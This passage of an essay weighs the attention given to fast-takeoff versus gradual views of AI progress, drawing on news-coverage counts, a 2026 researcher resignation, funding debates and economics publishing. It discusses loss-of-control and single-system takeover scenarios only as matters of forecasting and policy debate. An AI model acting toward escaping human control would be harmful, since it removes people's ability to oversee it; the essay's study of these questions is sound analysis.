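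The gap is therefore narrower than in 2017, but it hasn't closed. Becker's book covers much more than takeoff, and Vinding's has had far fewer readers than Bostrom's. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027.

### What the press counts measure

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could count towards several categories.

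| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the AI articles in the collection. The language model made mistakes, but they are unlikely to change the result much. In a comparison with human judgements, it found at least 70 percent of the harms that belonged in this category. If it missed the other 30 percent and wrongly included none, the true figure would be about 10 percent instead of 7. A bigger problem is that Allaham and colleagues could read only about a quarter of the articles they identified, because many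 were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a similar count of 12,385 articles from six countries, also found that the press wrote most about social and economic harm and deliberate misuse. In the United States, 37 percent of the articles covered social and economic harm, 31 percent covered misuse, and 20 percent covered safety, failures and limitations. That last category combines ordinary malfunctions with dangerous capabilities, so it can't be compared with the 7 percent above.

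The tone of coverage did change after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that later articles contained much more warning language and more mentions of "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were.

Until late 2024, a typical newspaper story about the harms of AI was about jobs or fake videos, not superintelligence. This counts against the idea that talk of an intelligence explosion crowded other topics out of the news, but it doesn't show that the gradual view was covered fairly. A story about lost jobs may assume gradual progress without giving a reason to expect it, and a story about extinction may not involve a sudden takeoff.

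Spending on AI safety is also weak evidence that the gradual view is neglected. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They think such research gets far too much money compared with work on present harms. Much safety research would be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, and Christiano worked on AI safety while arguing that takeoff would be continuous.

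None of these figures shows whether the gradual view gets less attention than its support warrants. A better test would be to count how many of the articles that discuss superintelligence give a reason to doubt a fast takeoff.

### Autumn 2026

Public attention then moved sharply towards self-improving AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that the Wall Street Journal covered it within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment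 science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right.

Governments took up the subject too. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control.

The press counts were finished long before this, so they can't show how far coverage shifted. Coxon and Burnham were warning that self-improving AI is near and dangerous, which many people who expect a gradual rise could accept, so the shift doesn't quite favor Bostrom's side. Neither warning depends on one system outgrowing the rest of the world, and Coxon's is about companies racing each other.

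Alarm about AI can even help doubters get heard, because editors and conference organizers look for someone to disagree. Hanson restated his case in 2023 in response to alarm about ChatGPT, and Kapoor debated *AI 2027* within weeks of its publication.

### Why a sudden takeoff gets more attention

An obvious explanation is that dramatic stories spread more widely. Fisher and Severini give an example. In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the warnings when he proposed new international measures on AI. Fisher and Severini point out that he presented the statement as the general view of experts, who were deeply divided. They argue that people debate whether advanced AI will save or destroy humanity and skip the earlier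 question of whether it will transform society at all.

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding suggests that something similar happens among people who work on AI risk. He describes a "collective availability heuristic". The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If a community keeps discussing one scenario and builds its vocabulary around it, the scenario will seem more likely to its members than the evidence justifies. One of his examples of such vocabulary is "takeoff", which implies a single departure from the ground even when people call it slow.

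This is plausible but hard to test. Drama can't be the whole explanation, since extinction is a very dramatic subject but appeared in only 7 percent of the articles about AI's harms.

The gradual view has also lacked an organization or an agreed argument. Fisher and Severini divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, whom they describe as a collective reaction rather than an organized camp. Some skeptics deny that a machine can be intelligent at all, while others make their own forecasts, in which growth levels off. The people who doubt an explosion are just as divided. Hanson and Hawkins, for example, have nearly opposite theories of the mind. A journalist can ask Bostrom or Yudkowsky for the case for an explosion, but no one person can give the case against it on behalf of all the doubters.

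The success of *AI as Normal Technology* supports this explanation. Much of its content was familiar from Cowen and other economists, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people already shared their framework without stating it. The framework got a lot of coverage once they named it and defended it regularly. Interest in AI was also enormous when the paper was published, which may explain some of that coverage.

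The same observation explains why the view can be common but barely visible. People who expect technology to develop roughly as it always has seldom think of this as a position that needs defending, so they write about other subjects, as Vinding complained in 2017.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Critics of the AI industry often blame neglect of the gradual view on vested interests. Müller and Spielkamp argue that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. The companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control, and then profits no longer matter. They can also point to their safety research as proof that they are responsible, and avoid harder questions about the harm their products do now. Campaigners against human extinction from AI benefit too, since their funding and influence depend on people taking the threat seriously.

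Some evidence supports the argument. Müller and Spielkamp mention that a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's meetings on AI policy. Luke Kemp and a co-author said that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing a critique of research on existential risk, largely for fear of offending funders. That is direct evidence of pressure on critics, though the critique was about the field's methods, not takeoff.

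But by dkalish's account, the Senate meetings produced little regulation and "a lot of buzzwords" about innovation. Both sides also have interests at stake. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if politicians think AI is an ordinary technology, and AlgorithmWatch competes for the same attention and money as the groups it criticizes. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, so at least some of the people who talk about superintelligence make sacrifices to do so.

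### The part universities play

Academic economics is slow to publish on advanced AI, but this has mostly kept out work that opposes the gradual view. Growiec, the economist who considers AI an extinction risk, says that reviewers hate unfamiliar models and that editors prefer to avoid risks. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on how the risk of extinction should affect economic decisions. Journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. When one did send it out, a reviewer objected that the probabilities were subjective, though any probability of an event that has never happened must be. Growiec says that economists find it much easier to publish small changes to existing models, and those models usually produce gradual effects.

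In economics journals, then, the gradual view is the default, and the intelligence explosion gets little attention. Growiec is only one author, but his experience fits the surveys, in which most economists forecast modest growth.

Academics' reluctance to take up the question may still have hurt the gradual view in public. Fisher and Severini think that historians, philosophers and social scientists have been dismissive of long-range questions about technology, especially when people in the tech industry raise them. As a result, the debate went on without academic review. Most scholars who thought an explosion was a silly idea didn't write papers to refute it, and Thorstad's systematic reply to Bostrom came out ten years after the book. A reader looking for expert opinion in those years would have found a detailed case for an explosion and very little against it in the journals.

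### How much attention each view deserves

Whether a view is neglected depends partly on how much attention it gets, which is a factual question even if nobody has measured it well. It also depends on how much attention the view deserves, and that varies with what the attention is for.

An article about what experts think should reflect how many of them hold each view. In 2023, more AI researchers doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion than found it likely, so presenting an explosion as the expert view misleads readers, as does presenting it as a fringe belief.

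If the aim is to prepare, the stakes matter as well as the odds, which is why people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10 percent chance and a gradual one 90 percent, and that a disaster would be equally bad in either case. An hour of work on the fast case is then worth more than an hour on the gradual one only if it lowers the chance of disaster there by more than nine times as much. That could well be true, because people could learn from early mistakes in a gradual takeoff but would have to rely on existing preparations in a fast one.

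Vinding isn't convinced that the fast case should take priority. He argues that bad values could also become permanent through a slow process, and that people may have a better chance of preventing this when change is slow. He adds that anyone hoping to influence the one system that takes over the world has to guess in advance which it will be. If many companies develop AI, then laws and social norms may be a better way to influence all of them at once.

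Hanson goes further and argues that unless an explosion is likely, most people have little reason to work on AI risk now. Companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and law, competition and politics mostly keep them in check. He expects the same methods to work on AI systems as long as no single system becomes stronger than all the others together. In the AI Impacts interview, he added that people will know more about the problem later, so spending money on it now needs special justification.

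Waiting was easier to defend when Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away. His argument also assumes that courts and regulators can keep up, which is doubtful in the economy he predicts, where output doubles every few months. Such an economy would grow more than a hundredfold during a two-year court case.

Some preparations are worthwhile whether AI advances gradually or suddenly. In their debate, Kapoor and Lifland agreed that AI companies should disclose more about what their models can do, and that governments should get better at handling sudden disruption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of his keynote, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past, and that people should take that possibility seriously.

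Hanson's point about probability still holds, however, because if a local explosion is the case in which ordinary safeguards fail, people need to know how likely one is before they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. Since he complained in 2017, economists have begun to answer part of this question by estimating whether AI research could speed itself up without limit. Far fewer people have studied whether the gains would stay inside one company.
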